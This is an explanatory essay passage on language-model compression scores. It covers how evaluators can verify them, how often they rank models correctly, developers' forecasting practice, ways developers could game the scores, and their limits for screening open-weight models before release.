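An evaluator with early access may get only the finished assistant through an ordinary interface, which isn't enough to calculate a compression score for the base model. The developer could run the base model on the evaluator's text, but the text would no longer be secret and the evaluator would have to trust the reported score. To reduce both problems, the developer can first publish a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter does. The evaluator then collects new text and gives it to the developer. If the evaluator can later run the model with that hash, even on a small sample, they could easily expose a false score.

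An outsider can do very little with a reported compression score unless the developer also names the text and explains how it measured the score. Gemma-4-31B needs about three times as many bits per byte for English fiction as for C++ code, so a score of 0.5 bits per byte could be excellent or poor, depending on the text. If the text is public, the outsider can run open models on it in the same way and see where the reported score falls among theirs.

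### How often would the ranking be right?

Suppose a developer reports a trustworthy bits per character (BPC) figure for web pages, and it is slightly lower than a rival's. The 2024 knowledge line gives an idea of how much that means. A difference of 0.01 BPC corresponds to about 1.4 points, and models typically miss the line by about 2 points. In a comparison both models can miss, so the typical error in the difference between them is 2 × √2, or 2.8 points. The chance that the model with the lower BPC also has the higher score is then

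P = Φ(140 × gap ÷ 2.8),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution, or bell curve, that is less than z standard deviations above the mean. For a gap of 0.01, z is 0.5 and P is 69%. The last column below repeats the calculation for models that typically miss the line by 5 points.

| Gap in BPC | Typical error of 2 points | Typical error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | 58% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 65% |
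| 0.03 | 93% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 84% |

The first of these error columns assumes that the errors are normally distributed, independent and equally large for all models. We can check the result by counting, using the scores that Huang and colleagues published. Their 19 general-purpose models form 171 pairs, in one of which both models have the same BPC.

| Gap in BPC | Pairs | Lower BPC goes with the higher score |
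|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.010 | 19 | 68% |
| 0.011 to 0.020 | 28 | 71% |
| 0.021 to 0.040 | 42 | 90% |
| More than 0.040 | 81 | 100% |

The count agrees quite well with the formula, but the test is generous because the line was fitted to these same models. The 170 pairs also come from only 19 models, so they provide far less evidence than 170 separate observations would.

The errors are clearly not independent, though, since all three Llama-2 models score between 2.5 and 3 points below the line. Errors shared within a family cancel out when we compare two of its models, so the formula overstates the uncertainty in that comparison. They don't cancel when we compare models from different developers, however many sizes each developer releases.

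The count also looks much worse among the seven models with the lowest BPC, where only 11 of 20 pairs are in the right order. That is hardly better than guessing. These models' average scores are so close that prompt wording alone could reorder them. An unreleased model that people care about is likely to have a low BPC too.

A more serious assumption is that the new model comes from the same population as the old ones. The 2-point error reflects how much training recipes differed among models released up to early 2024. A model whose pretraining data includes far more exercises than theirs did can miss the line by much more, as Qwen3-8B does in mathematics, and its BPC would not reveal this. If the typical error is 5 points, ranking two models by BPC gives the wrong order about one time in six, even when they differ by 0.05.

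A new frontier model would probably also lie outside the fitted range, where a straight line and an S-curve give different predictions and there are no earlier models to test them against. Compression also differs less between models in that range. In the July 2026 results from Tan and colleagues, four of the five models with the best average compression are within 0.005 BPB of one another. If the 2024 line still applied, ranking any two of those four by compression would give the correct benchmark order at most about 60% of the time.

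### What developers have done with it

The best-known forecast of this kind is OpenAI's for GPT-4, which the company described in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. It trained smaller models in the same way, with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

L(C) = a × C^b + c,

where C is training compute and c is the loss that more compute can't remove. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the final loss came out very close to it. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of the coding benchmark HumanEval, using models with up to a thousandth of the compute. However, the company said that some abilities remained hard to predict.

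Members of the GPT-4.5 team were still using the same idea two years later. In a recorded conversation in April 2025, they described OpenAI's own code repository as a good held-out test because they knew it wasn't on the public internet. They were wary of tests that people can easily read and understand, such as exam questions, because a model may do well on them by memorising similar material. They were more confident about predicting the loss than about predicting which abilities would come with it.

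Private code is hard for outsiders to use as evidence because only the company can run the test. The test also becomes less independent as the company's models write more of the code, since models can easily predict their own writing.

Open projects use compression in similar ways. OLMo 3's developers compared small experimental models by the bits per byte (BPB) they needed to encode correct benchmark answers, because the usual scores are too noisy at that size. Marin, which publishes its training runs as they happen, tracks BPB on held-out text during training. Neither practice is a forecast like OpenAI's, but the July 2026 data include the finished models from both projects, so it's possible to test whether a small model's compression predicts that of a larger one from the same family.

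The test borrows the size curve for compression rate (CR) from Tan and colleagues, with its limit of 5.328% and its exponent of −0.290. If P is the number of parameters and each family follows the same pattern, then

CR of the large model = 5.328 + (CR of the small model − 5.328) × (P of the large model ÷ P of the small model)^−0.290.

| Small model | Its CR (%) | Large model | Predicted CR (%) | Actual CR (%) |
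|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 7.54 | OLMo-3-32B | 6.77 | 6.79 |
| Marin-8B | 7.16 | Marin-32B | 6.55 | 6.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.05 | Qwen2.5-32B | 6.45 | 6.45 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6.57 | Gemma-3-27B | 6.31 | 6.30 |
| RWKV7-G1J-7.2B | 6.71 | RWKV7-G1J-13.3B | 6.48 | 6.31 |

Three of the five predictions are within 0.02 percentage points. This makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the curve already reflects the larger models. The Marin prediction is too optimistic by 0.33 points, or 0.026 BPB, which would correspond to nearly 4 points on the 2024 knowledge line. Marin's developers trained the larger model on only about half as many tokens as the smaller one, which probably explains much of the error. OpenAI avoided this problem by predicting from compute, which depends on both the size of a model and the amount of training.

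So a developer that keeps its training recipe the same can often forecast, before training its next model, how well that model will compress text. Turning that forecast into benchmark scores is a separate step with all the problems described in the previous sections.

### Gaming the score

Huang and colleagues recommend compression partly because evaluators can easily replace the text, which makes overfitting harder than with a fixed benchmark. They quote Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, as a warning about benchmark scores. The law also applies to compression scores if developers start to compete on them.

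The crudest way to cheat is to train on the test text, which can also happen by accident as a public test set ages.

A developer can also train on text that closely resembles the test text. Huang and colleagues converted mathematics papers from LaTeX to Markdown with pandoc, cleaned web pages and code with separate public sets of filters, and released the whole pipeline so that others could collect newer samples. A developer could use the same pipeline to produce as much similar training text as it wanted. The model would learn how pandoc formats formulas or what filtered pages look like, and would compress every test document into fewer bits without getting better at mathematics.

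But training on similar text isn't always cheating. Thrush and colleagues chose training data from websites where low loss goes with high benchmark scores. They prove that if their formula for benchmark error holds and no website has a negative weight, training on the sites in proportion to their weights gives the lowest expected error. A model trained this way would compress the chosen text better and also score higher. The proof assumes that the relation found among existing models still holds once somebody trains for it, which would fail if the better compression came only from learning the formatting. An outsider can't tell from a lower BPB whether the model learned only formatting or something that also raises its scores.

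The easiest way for a developer to mislead is to score its model on many kinds of text and report only the one where it does best. This requires no training. The next table ranks some of the 11 models with more than 20 billion parameters in the July 2026 results, with 1 for the best compression.

| Model | English fiction | Mathematics papers | Average of 14 kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1 | 5 | 1 |
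| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Marin-32B | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11 | 3 | 9 |

Marin-32B could be third or last, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B first or second to last, with every figure honestly measured.

The choice of average can also change which model ranks higher. Ten of the 14 kinds of text are scientific papers or code, so a plain average favours models that are good at technical text. By that average, where lower is better, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (6.24%) beats RWKV7-G1J-13.3B (6.31%). If papers, code, encyclopedias, news and fiction each counted for a fifth, the RWKV model would win by 7.16% to 7.28%, although it has less than half as many parameters.

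An evaluator can prevent selective reporting by publishing a protocol before seeing any results. The protocol would specify the sources, dates, filters, context window and weighting, and require a result for every kind of text. Tan and colleagues do much of this by publishing their code and reporting results in all 14 categories for all 80 models.

To rule out training on the test text, an evaluator needs text that the developer can't have had. The evaluator can keep a collection secret, but then has to run the model themselves, because sending the text to the developer's servers would reveal it. Text collected after the developer has fixed the weights avoids that problem. The developer could still train on similar documents, but would gain less from doing so if the evaluator changed the sources and filters between rounds. If a model's lead shrinks sharply when the filters change, the model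 was probably fitted to the kind of text the old filters selected.

An evaluator who distrusts the reported probabilities could also ask for the compressed file. If the evaluator runs a decoder that uses the fixed weights and recovers the exact text from the file, the file's size proves the score. Compression contests check their entries this way. The developer would still have to let the evaluator run the model, perhaps on the developer's own machines.

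### Screening open-weight models

Releasing a model's weights is nearly irreversible, because anyone can copy them, fine-tune them and remove the developer's safeguards. A developer therefore has a reason to find out before release whether the model is much more capable than those already available.

A compression score is an easy first check, because the developer can compute it for every checkpoint without writing questions about a dangerous subject or marking the answers. It also measures the base model, so refusals don't lower it. An assistant trained to decline questions about pathogens would score badly on a test of pathogen biology, but its base model would still predict biology papers well. If a new model compresses such papers far better than any open model does, that's a good reason to test it more thoroughly before release.

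The check is coarse because the 11 largest models in the July 2026 results all have compression rates between 6.43% and 6.78% on biology preprints, a range of only 0.028 BPB. A new model could fall in the middle of that range and still have different abilities from the others. Tan and colleagues compare these scores only with MMLU, which consists of exam questions. A correlation with exam results is weak evidence about whether a model could help someone through a laboratory procedure.

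Using the compression score to decide that a model needs no extra safeguards would be a mistake. Suppose a developer requires them for any model that scores over 60 on some test, and the compression score predicts 57 for its new model. If the typical prediction error is 2 points, the model has about a 7% chance of scoring over 60, but the chance rises to 27% if the error is 5 points, which a new training recipe could easily cause.

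Even a perfect prediction would apply only to the model as released. Llemma-7B is a mathematical model made by further training Llama-2-7B on code and then on mathematics. In the 2024 results, Llama-2-7B compresses mathematics papers to 0.500 BPC and scores 21.3 on the mathematics benchmarks. Llemma-7B compresses them to 0.431 BPC and scores 34.7, almost the same as Llama-1-65B, a model nine times its size. Llemma-7B's better compression reflects its improvement, but nobody could have predicted that improvement from Llama-2-7B's compression, because it came from data that other people added later.

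Reinforcement learning can later make a model much better at solving problems while making it worse at predicting ordinary text. Users can also improve its results by adding search tools or letting it try a problem many times. How much a model gains from these methods depends on the money, data and skill of whoever has the weights. The base models' compression scores help predict which of two very unequal models will be better after the same fine-tuning, but they don't set an upper limit on how good either can become.

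A developer worried about later misuse can learn more by fine-tuning the model on text and exercises from the dangerous subject before release, as a misuser would, and then testing it on actual tasks. Compression scores could help the developer decide which checkpoints and subjects are worth the expense, as long as it doesn't treat a poor score as a reason to skip the test.
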